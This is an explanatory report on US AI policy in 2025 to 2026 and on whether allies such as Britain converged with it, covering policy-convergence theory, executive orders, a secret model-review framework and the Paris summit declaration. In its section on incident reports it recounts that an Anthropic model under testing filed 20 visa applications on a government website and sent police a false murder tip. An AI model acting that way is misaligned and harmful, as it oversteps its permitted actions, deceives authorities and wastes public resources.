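# Is AI governance converging on a US-led approach? Allied governments and American AI policy, 2025 to 2026

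## What convergence on a US-led approach would mean

AI governance is the laws, treaties, technical standards, public agencies and voluntary commitments through which governments try to steer artificial intelligence. No world authority runs it. Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest models, so nearly every other government has to regulate, buy or test foreign systems. US requests therefore matter a good deal to American allies. Since January 2025, the second Trump administration has urged them to regulate lightly, adopt American technology and avoid any global AI regulator.

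Some observers suspect that Britain and other allies are going along with the US-led approach. When several European leaders called in 2025 for a pause in the European Union's AI Act, *The Washington Effect*, an article from the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis, raised the possibility that American deregulation was leading Europe to deregulate too. The article also reported practical reasons for a pause, since the technical standards that companies needed were still in draft and several member states had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the law. Either explanation would lead to a delay, so the delay alone cannot show which is right.

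### Convergence, alignment and coordination

The political scientist Christoph Knill gives the standard definition of convergence in *Cross-national policy convergence* (2005): any increase, over a given period, in the similarity of one or more features of a policy across a set of jurisdictions, whatever its cause. Alignment is narrower and means that one government deliberately changes its policy to match another's. (In computer science, the same word means making AI do what people intend.) Coordination means that governments act jointly, for instance by testing models together or agreeing on a common limit.

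Convergence, alignment and coordination can each happen without the others. Two neighbouring countries might have no minimum age for using AI chatbots until a scandal breaks in both and each parliament independently sets the limit at 16. Their policies have then converged without alignment or coordination. If instead the smaller country starts at 18 and the larger at 16, the smaller might align by lowering its limit to 16. But if the larger cuts its own limit to 13 in the same month, the gap grows from two years to three. The two countries could also keep their limits of 18 and 16 permanently while their regulators coordinate by sharing every report of harm and investigating cross-border cases together.

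The moving target in that example complicates any claim about a "US-led" approach. Researchers usually measure convergence by the spread of policies across all countries, and say that it has occurred when the standard deviation falls. Knill also lists a measure that fits the American case better, the change in each country's distance from an exemplary model, but the model can move. In an invented example that scores the strictness of AI rules from 0 to 10, the United States goes from 4 to 1, one ally from 5 to 3 and another from 9 to 7. All three have deregulated, but the allies' distances from the United States have grown, from 1 to 2 and from 5 to 6, and the standard deviation of the three scores has risen from about 2.2 to 2.5. In *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, Holzinger and Knill (2005) call this pattern divergence with common movement in the same direction.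 Both allies did move closer to the new American score of 1, so allies can move towards the US position without converging with the United States.

The answer also depends on which feature of a policy one compares, because governments can use the same terms and still disagree about whether to pass a law. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded the goals, methods and principles in 74 national AI strategies. Support for national research appeared in 71 and ethical use of AI in 68, but only 23 included human rights as a goal and fewer than 30 focused on legislation and regulation.

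### How policies spread

Political scientists call it policy diffusion when other countries' earlier choices systematically shape a government's decisions. Convergence is a result that diffusion can produce, but either can occur without the other. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) sets out four routes of diffusion to help explain why so many countries adopted free markets and democracy in the late twentieth century, a shift for which American power was also a popular explanation.

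Most people who speak of allies falling into line have coercion in mind. A powerful state coerces a weaker one by changing what it stands to gain or lose, for example by threatening tariffs or offering access to its market. To establish coercion, an analyst has to identify the state applying the pressure, show that it favours the policy in question, and trace how it applied the pressure. The countries that depend most on that state should also be the most likely to give way. Holzinger and Knill expect coercion by a single country to produce close copies in a small number of places. However, Simmons and colleagues note that some governments accept the conditions attached to International Monetary Fund loans because they want an outsider to impose them, and a minister who blames Washington for a decision may similarly have wanted it all along.

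Competition can lead governments to adopt similar rules without any government threatening another. If one country loosens its rules, its rivals have a reason to follow when investors move there, or when the rivals believe they will. Evidence of competition would be a country changing its rules after its direct competitors do. Simmons and colleagues describe a study by Duane Swank of the corporate tax changes that followed the American reform of 1986. Developed countries with market institutions like America's followed the reform most closely, and competition for investment explained this better than coercion, for which there was no evidence. The United States can therefore lead a change without demanding it. Lobbying by American technology companies probably also counts as competition rather than coercion, since Holzinger and Knill argue that firms have no political power of their own and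 so cannot force a government to do anything.

A government learns when it changes its beliefs because of what happened elsewhere. Adoption should then follow visible success, so an ally that copies an American policy within months of its announcement can hardly have learned from its results. In emulation, governments copy a prestigious country, their peers, or the advice of a respected circle of experts without being able to tell whether the policy works. Emulation is the hardest route to prove, because proving it largely means ruling out the other routes, and real episodes mix them. In the same collection as Swank's work, Chang Kil Lee and David Strang found that governments in the 1980s and 1990s acted on evidence that shrinking the public sector helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that large public sectors helped it.

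Governments may also have adopted similar policies independently, without any of the four routes. Simmons and colleagues treat independent choice as the null hypothesis, which a researcher must reject before claiming diffusion. Holzinger and Knill compare it to people opening their umbrellas at the same moment because it has started to rain. With AI, a new model reaches dozens of countries in the same week, and finance ministries all worry about missing the same boom. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) notes that the lists governments publish of their own AI systems may look alike because officials face similar administrative problems, or because there are only so many words for describing AI. Similar talk of growth is also weak evidence of influence. In Faveri and Bhasin's data, the aim of becoming an AI leader appears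 in 59 of 74 strategies, and in every year since 2017, so an ally that announced this aim in 2025 could have done so without Trump's influence.

### The Brussels effect

Before 2025, most speculation about whose AI rules would spread concerned the European Union. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules take hold abroad, largely through companies' own choices. A multinational facing a strict new EU rule can leave the European market, make a separate version of its product for Europe, or sell one compliant version worldwide. If a single version is cheaper, the rule takes effect de facto in countries that never passed it. The effect is de jure when foreign governments write similar rules themselves, sometimes because companies that already comply want their local rivals to bear the same cost.

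The model case was the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, cite a finding that 58% of popular websites offered American users two of its main rights, to have their data deleted and to take it elsewhere. They thought both forms of the Brussels effect were likely for parts of the AI Act, then a draft. Their conditions for the effect were a large market, a capable regulator, rules stricter than those elsewhere, customers who would keep buying the product if it became more expensive or worse, and a high cost of making separate versions.

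That last condition is the least likely to hold for AI. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) review the dispute in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Privacy law made companies rebuild their data systems, and they then had no reason to keep running laxer ones elsewhere. With AI, a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and prepare the extra European paperwork only for Europe. The counter-argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so a company that signs the code applies them in every market. There is little evidence on how companies behave. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that Mistral, a French company, was the only developer whose privacy documents explicitly referred to the AI Act, though privacy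 policies are a poor source of evidence on model safety. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few other governments imitating the EU, with Peru the clearest example.

A country that had no AI law in 2024 and declined to copy Europe's in 2025 has stayed where it was, so this disappointment is not evidence of American influence. American rules also cannot spread in the way that European ones were supposed to. A product that satisfies the strictest regulator is usually legal everywhere else, but one that satisfies only the most lenient is not. Siegmann and Anderljung did not expect the United States to pass stricter rules than the EU, so they thought a "Washington effect" unlikely. If light regulation is spreading from America, it must be spreading through something other than company compliance. There may also be no single leader. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*,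 describes an "experimentalist" alternative in which governments facing the same uncertainty watch one another's attempts, copy selectively and keep their own priorities.

### Where governments stood at the end of 2024

International work on AI was then largely about safety, and the United States took part. In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute to test these models. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and ten countries and the EU agreed to build a network of institutes. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had meanwhile produced a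 voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through its Hiroshima Process. Alden and Chan (2025), in *Towards a Johannesburg declaration on AI governance*, classify that code as "club governance", more concrete than the United Nations' efforts but open to the criticism that it excludes most countries. None of these texts was legally binding.

Domestic rules differed far more. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the federal government, but Congress had passed no general AI law, and a later president could cancel the order, as Trump did in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, in force from 1 August 2024, sorts uses of AI into four risk tiers (*Between Innovation and Oversight*, 2025) and places separate duties on general-purpose models. It also covers providers outside the EU if their systems' results affect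 people inside it (*What Does AI Success Look Like?*, 2026). Its first bans did not apply until February 2025. Britain had no AI statute, but the Labour Party had won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. In June 2024, *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski et al., 2024) already described regulation as fragmented and the European approach as at odds with American regulatory culture.

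### Four questions for each case

An ally that simply kept its 2024 policy would have ended up further from Washington, because Washington moved. The test therefore has to look at what each ally did:

1. What changed?
2. Did the change move the ally towards the US position of that date?
3. Did the United States cause it?
4. Does it bind?

Evidence of convergence has to show what changed, because much of the material in this field consists of speeches, and a speech may change nothing. When a government shelves a bill, the law stays the same, so the comparison has to be with what the government had publicly committed to do. Any claim that an ally moved toward the US position also needs a date, because American policy kept changing after January 2025 and an ally could match a position that Washington was about to abandon.

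Most claims of convergence will depend on whether the United States caused the policy change. The best evidence of American influence would be an ally reversing an established policy soon after a specific American demand, backed by a documented threat or offer, while similar countries that depend less on the United States keep their policies. The claim weakens if the ally had planned the step before Trump took office, or if countries with little to fear from Washington took it at the same time. Often an ally will have its own reasons to change as well as American pressure. *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, the German Marshall Fund's account of a December 2025 study tour, records American tariff threats and diplomatic pressure over EU technology laws. It also records that many EU officials supported the European Commission's own programme of lighter regulation, and that the Draghi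 report on European competitiveness had named regulation as a major obstacle in 2024. In such a case, only evidence of who asked for which clause, and when, can help separate the causes.

Whether a change is binding determines how much it matters and how easily the next government can undo it. A minister can quickly disown a summit declaration, but repealing a statute takes a parliament. A country that has built its public services on one foreign supplier may find leaving that supplier harder still, even if no treaty obliges it to stay. Schwab and colleagues looked at rules relevant to general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions imposed a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated. Most of these governments had little regulation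 of frontier developers to give up, so any American influence over them is more likely to show in what they sign, what they buy and which laws they never write.

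## The US position and how it changed from 2025 to 2026

### Deregulation in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own order, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to find and undo anything they had done under Biden's order that hindered that goal. The president's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

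In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American AI safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that censorship and regulation had been presented as national security for too long. CAISI continued to test models under voluntary agreements with developers and concentrated on what Lutnick called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The institute had recently helped found the international network of safety institutes, and it was now expected to resist such regulation by other members' governments.

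### What the AI Action Plan asked of other governments

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Two of its three pillars are domestic plans to speed up innovation and to build data centres, chip factories and power infrastructure. The third, on diplomacy and security, is the fullest statement from 2025 of what the US wanted from its allies.

The White House wanted allies, first of all, to buy American AI. Its plan called for exporting the full range of the technology, from chips to applications and standards, "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", because countries that could not buy from the United States would turn to its rivals. Trump ordered a programme to promote these exports on the day the plan was published. The White House also wanted allies to adopt American export controls on advanced chips and the tools for making them, and not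 to sell China what American companies no longer could. If allies made such sales anyway, the plan proposed secondary tariffs and wider use of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology.

The plan objects to international governance under a heading about countering Chinese influence. The White House listed the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and other bodies that had proposed frameworks for AI, and complained that too many of these efforts promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct with cultural agendas at odds with American values. It also said that Chinese companies had tried to use some of them to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Vice-President JD Vance had already attacked excessive regulation at the Paris summit that February. Under the plan, American diplomats were to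 argue within the international bodies for rules that favour innovation, and it did not propose leaving them.

Chinese influence cannot be the whole reason, because the list includes the G7, which China does not belong to. One of the codes the White House had in mind was probably the G7's 2023 code of conduct, which the United States helped write. An alliance of democracies that wrote binding rules for AI developers would therefore have met the same opposition as a UN agency.

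The plan backed only one of its requests to allies with a threat. An ally that sold chipmaking tools to China risked tariffs, but the plan proposed no penalty for an ally that passed an AI law. Trump separately threatened tariffs over European technology laws.

### The attempt to override state laws

The states were the administration's main obstacle at home. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The Action Plan then proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. On 11 December Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Gao Ya (高雅, 2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the Commerce Department had to list the state laws it judged too burdensome, and that the administration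 considered using federal grants to press states to drop them.

By August 2026, California, New York and other states had AI safety laws. A president cannot repeal state laws; only Congress or the courts can overturn them. California's law has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so they were under binding rules at home while Washington was advising other countries against such rules. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed using the states as a route to a national law. According to Gao, Lehane wanted several large states to pass similar laws, after which Congress could adopt the common text for the whole country.

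An ally that wants to copy "the American approach" must therefore choose between the federal government's advice and the law American developers have to obey.

### The order of June 2026

The federal position changed in spring 2026. Officials argued for months over the danger that advanced models would speed up cyberattacks, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, a law firm's briefing. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he postponed it after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other partners. The order he signed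 on 2 June allows up to 30 days. Some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the two texts.

The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a staged process. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, runs classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, and its director decides whether they are strong enough to make it a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building the model. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so that operators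 of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. The 30-day period ends when the partners receive the model, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release.

Developers can decline all of this. Trump's order expressly denies officials any authority to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Its binding instructions are for federal agencies, which had to prioritise their own cyber defences and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The tests are also narrow, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model.

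*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. This slightly overstates the change. The Action Plan had already made CAISI responsible for evaluating frontier systems for national security risks, and according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, Google and Microsoft had agreed in May to give the government access to their models. But the order did give the NSA the deciding role, set a period of access, and commit a president who had campaigned against Biden's AI rules to a form of government review. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes the new stance as "custodial".

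In June 2026, the United States moved towards Britain's policy on testing AI models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute had by then been doing such testing for about two years, also by voluntary agreement. The two countries' policies were more alike that summer than a year earlier, although Britain had not changed its own to match Washington's.

### The national security memorandum

Trump signed a second directive on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) governs how the American military and intelligence agencies use AI. It replaces a Biden memorandum and mainly aims to speed up adoption. Agencies have 120 days to rewrite their buying procedures so they can buy the most advanced models quickly and from several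 suppliers. The use of several suppliers is a response to "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", which Trump blamed on earlier administrations.

The memorandum has more force over companies than the June order because it works through contracts. Agencies must ensure that companies cannot switch off, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. Agencies must also end the contracts of any supplier that repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to the White House within 30 days. Allied governments that buy American models have the same reason to worry that a supplier could switch the models off, but they have less power to prevent it.

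The memorandum requires the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI technologies, and on foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American national security, economic security or competitiveness. The wording is not limited to adversaries, so it could cover an ally's AI law if officials decided that the law harmed American competitiveness. The next sentence suggests that Trump's advisers were thinking mainly of China, since it requires the State Department to plan how to share the findings with allies and address the threats together. Even if they were, the memorandum makes other countries' AI rules a subject for intelligence work, and it does not call for joint rules or common tests.

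### A review framework that nobody outside could read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they met the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. On 4 August more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, sent representatives to the White House to go through the text. People at the meeting told reporters that the framework covers only closed models, which a developer keeps on its own servers. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports that open models, which anyone can download and modify, are exempt.

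Exempting open models leaves a large gap in a policy about hacking, because a developer cannot recall an open model once people have copied it, and its safeguards are easier to remove. But the administration had commercial reasons to be lenient. The Action Plan encouraged open American models to win foreign users, and Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argued that these models increase competition and help defenders as well as attackers.

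Five Democratic senators objected to the secrecy and asked the White House for the criteria it used to assess models. A coalition of groups from left and right called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that had seen the text over open-source developers, most of whom had not. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

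Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that the result was a system of soft compliance. Companies could refuse in theory, but not once the White House had decided a model was a security risk. The export controls the Commerce Department had placed on two Anthropic models in June support this view, since they showed what an uncooperative company might face.

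Secrecy also limits what an ally can copy. A foreign ministry can adopt the general idea that a government should see powerful models early, but it cannot copy a threshold or testing method it has not read. Any resemblance between an ally's pre-release tests and the American ones in autumn 2026 would have to come from private contact between officials, suggestions from the companies, or chance.

### Disputes over who should be in charge

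The administration had not settled who would run the reviews. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that in July it was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with the industry's help. The regulator would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms must belong to FINRA and fund it. FINRA examines their conduct and can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees its work.

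The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in late July that the industry and the administration could soon agree on an AI regulator. Google had proposed a similar body, backed by industry and overseen by the federal government, to check voluntary safety audits. Anthropic wanted more, including mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models. Officials circulated a draft order to create the regulator, but it stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Even a signed order could not by itself have forced AI companies to join such a body. Brokers have to join FINRA because Congress passed a law that requires it.

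CAISI was meanwhile losing influence. The June order put the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of the framework. It gave the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, only a consulting role, which the May draft had not included. The centre's director had lost the job in April within days of starting, and the replacement resigned after a few months. By November the centre had no permanent head and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

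In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story from The Information, gives two accounts of the reason, which could both be true. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre, while a White House official blamed poor coordination by the Commerce Department. Critics feared that political appointees would soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought that staff closer to the president might get more money and attention.

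These disputes matter abroad because an ally that wants to coordinate on testing needs a US counterpart. In the second half of 2026, a British official with a worrying test result could have taken it to the Commerce Department, the NSA, the National Cyber Director or the White House science office, without knowing which could act on it.

### The demand for incident reports

In his public remarks in September, Trump moved back towards deregulation. He dismissed calls for AI rules and said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. On 29 September he and the heads of leading AI companies announced an accord under which the companies would police themselves, with internal and external reviews of their technology, as AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*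 (2026) reports. The administration did not explain how it would check that the companies complied.

Ten days later, on 9 October, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, issued a much sharper statement. Anthropic had told the government that one of its models, while being tested, had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. An Anthropic model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. In response, the task force demanded that every AI company immediately disclose incidents involving its models, repair any harm and take steps to prevent a repetition, and it wrote that this process "is not optional." *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the statement in full.

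The legal basis for this demand is thin. The statement cites no statute, specifies no penalty, and does not define "incident" or "immediately." Federal agencies normally make binding rules by using authority from Congress and first publishing a draft for comment, and the task force did neither. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the frontier developers, but governments generally use such memorandums when they do not intend to create enforceable duties. California's reporting law, which the administration wanted to override, was more binding than the federal demand.

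The demand may still have changed what companies did. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's co-chairs, also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers. Another co-chair is a senior Pentagon official. A developer with government contracts would have taken a serious risk by ignoring them.

The task force did not adopt its charter until mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). By November it was discussing how to get companies in critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks, while the law behind the existing exchange of information on cyber threats was due to expire in December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software vendor Emergent, the task force also urged agencies to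 limit the liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. This is a weak source, but the step would make sense for a body that could not compel anyone to report.

### Guardrails and the new Congress

On 3 November the Republicans lost both the House and the Senate. In an interview that CBS broadcast five days later, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. But he warned against rules that would drop America to "a deep second position", because he said China places no such limits on AI. China has in fact had binding rules for public chatbots and other generative systems since 2023. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) notes that it was unclear what level of safeguards he would accept. Trump had dismissed AI rules in September, so the remark is evidence of a change in tone, but no order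 or bill had yet followed from it.

From January 2027 Democrats will control the committees of both chambers. They will be able to call officials to testify, subpoena the unpublished framework, and use spending bills to press for a larger testing centre that publishes its results. Passing a general AI law will be harder. Bills from the old Congress, including the bipartisan FRONTIER Act on frontier models, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Trump can also veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require a large number of Republican votes.

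Congress has even less control over the American position on global rules, because the president conducts negotiations with other countries. Some Republicans want a change. Brian Fitzpatrick, a congressman from Pennsylvania, warned in late November of the dangers of AI without international guardrails and urged Congress to work towards a global solution, according to CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*. But Congress cannot make a president negotiate a treaty, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.

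### What stayed constant and what changed

Trump's aim of American dominance did not change. The orders of January 2025 and June 2026 both use the phrase "global AI dominance". His opposition to international regulation did not soften either. The June order names no foreign government as a partner in testing, and under NSPM-11, allies receive American findings. The administration also kept rejecting any federal licence for AI models, even when it wanted to see them before release.

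The White House changed its view of government review. In 2025 it mostly presented safety rules as an obstacle to American companies, although CAISI continued its tests. By October 2026 the White House wanted early access to the strongest closed models and demanded reports when they misbehaved.

Whether an ally's policy on frontier models brought it closer to the US position can therefore depend on the date. A government that dropped plans for mandatory testing in 2025 moved closer to the US position at the time, but one that ended voluntary testing in autumn 2026 would have moved further away. The date matters much less for policy on global bodies, since an ally that supported a new international regulator would have disagreed with the US at any point in the two years.

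## The Paris summit of February 2025 and Britain's refusal to sign

The claim that Britain follows Washington on AI rests largely on its refusal to sign a declaration on AI at the Paris summit. About 60 governments and international bodies signed it on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump's return to office, but the United States and Britain refused. Rachovitsa (2025) argues in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that Britain turned away from AI safety that year to align with American priorities, and that the refusal made the shift plain. The British government denied that its decision had anything to do with the United States.

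### The declaration

The AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February was the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. France, which chaired it with India, widened the agenda from the safety of frontier models to public-interest uses of AI, jobs, culture, trust and global governance. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, whereas Britain had capped its summit at 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

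The declaration is called the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Its signatories affirmed six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on work
- sustainability "for people and the planet"
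- international cooperation on governance

The signatories attached few actions to these aims. A group of founding members launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories on jobs.

Britain's complaints concerned governance and security. On governance, the signatories recognised the need for dialogue and for "a global reflection" on questions ranging from safety to gender equality. They also reaffirmed their commitment to start two United Nations processes, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel. On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised further work on transparency and the integrity of information. But they set no limits on dangerous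 models and made no plans for testing them. At Seoul, governments had agreed to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published a draft dated 30 January, pointed out that the thresholds were missing.

Diplomats had mostly settled the text before the leaders arrived. The European Commission discussed drafts with EU member states three times in January and submitted a final version on 4 February, according to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). By the evening of 6 February, every member state had voted to endorse it (Council of the EU, *End of written procedure*, 2025). But one sentence on governance changed before publication. In the Council's 7 February version, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial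 Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories had "worked towards a mapping" of existing areas of AI governance. In the published text, as in the January draft, they only take note of discussions in other forums, which made the statement a little vaguer on governance, the subject Britain complained about.

### Who signed, and what a signature means

News reports put the number of signatories between 57 and 61, partly because countries could still sign after the ceremony. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 states, including the Vatican, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. China, India, Japan and South Korea are on it. Every G7 member except the United States and Britain signed, as did the other three members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Turkey had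 signed at Bletchley but are not on the Paris list, though this does not show that they refused to sign.

Signing a summit declaration creates no legal duty. The EU classed the Paris text as a "non-binding instrument", meaning a political statement rather than a treaty. A state that joins a treaty consents to be bound under international law, normally by ratifying it after signature. The British government must lay most treaties before Parliament before it can ratify them. A declaration needs no ratification, no court can enforce it, and a government that ignores it faces embarrassment at most. Governments promised to work on the Seoul thresholds, for example, but arrived in Paris without them and faced no penalty.

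Declarations still have some use, because officials quote their wording when negotiating the next text and campaigners quote it when a government goes back on its word. Governments that signed in Paris also expressed support for the UN processes, but they did not have to pass a law, fund an observatory or test a model. Japan's and Australia's signatures are therefore poor evidence that either country rejected the American approach at home, and Britain's refusal to sign is equally poor evidence about British law.

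### Vance's speech

Vance addressed the leaders on 11 February, shortly before London confirmed its refusal. He told them he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he made four main points. He said that American AI would remain the "gold standard" and that the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and that American AI would not be turned into a tool of authoritarian censorship. Finally, he said the administration would keep AI "pro-worker", because he believed AI would make people more productive and never replace them.

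Vance offered other governments partnership under international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it, and invited them to copy the American model "if it makes sense for your nations". Citing reports that some governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, he said "America cannot and will not accept that", but named no penalty. He criticised two European laws by name: the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, and the General Data Protection Regulation. With China's vice-premier sitting a few yards away, he also told the audience that working with authoritarian regimes on technology never pays off.

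Vance objected to regulation of American companies, but the declaration did not regulate anyone. His speech is therefore better evidence of pressure on a country planning an AI law, as Britain then was, than of pressure to reject this text. The American objections were also already public the day before his speech, when Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Politico that the UK was still negotiating.

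### The British and American objections

A government spokesperson said Britain did not sign because the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The spokesperson also said Britain had "agreed with much" of it, as BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports. Downing Street added, "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

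The United States did not immediately explain its refusal, so the accounts of its objections are second-hand. CSIS reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. An official from a country that signed also told the Financial Times that the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off, in an article reposted by Unique Tokens as *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. According to The Times, as cited in Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the United States had stipulated that the text should not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If The Times was right, the declaration met only the first of these conditions. It contains nothing on existential risk, but it covers the environment and names several UN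 initiatives.

The American and British governments seem to have wanted opposite things on governance. Washington thought the declaration said too much about international governance, while London said it offered too little of practical use. Adding a firm plan for a global body would have answered the British complaint but made the American one worse. Britain also joined the summit's coalition for sustainable AI, so it evidently did not share the American dislike of environmental language.

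"Practical clarity" could mean either that Britain wanted the signatories to agree on more or that it was wary of endorsing UN processes whose powers nobody had yet defined. The second reading would bring Britain much closer to the American view. Anonymous briefings supported both readings. A person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", while a government source told The Guardian that it was not strong enough on security (*US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on ‘inclusive’ AI*, 2025).

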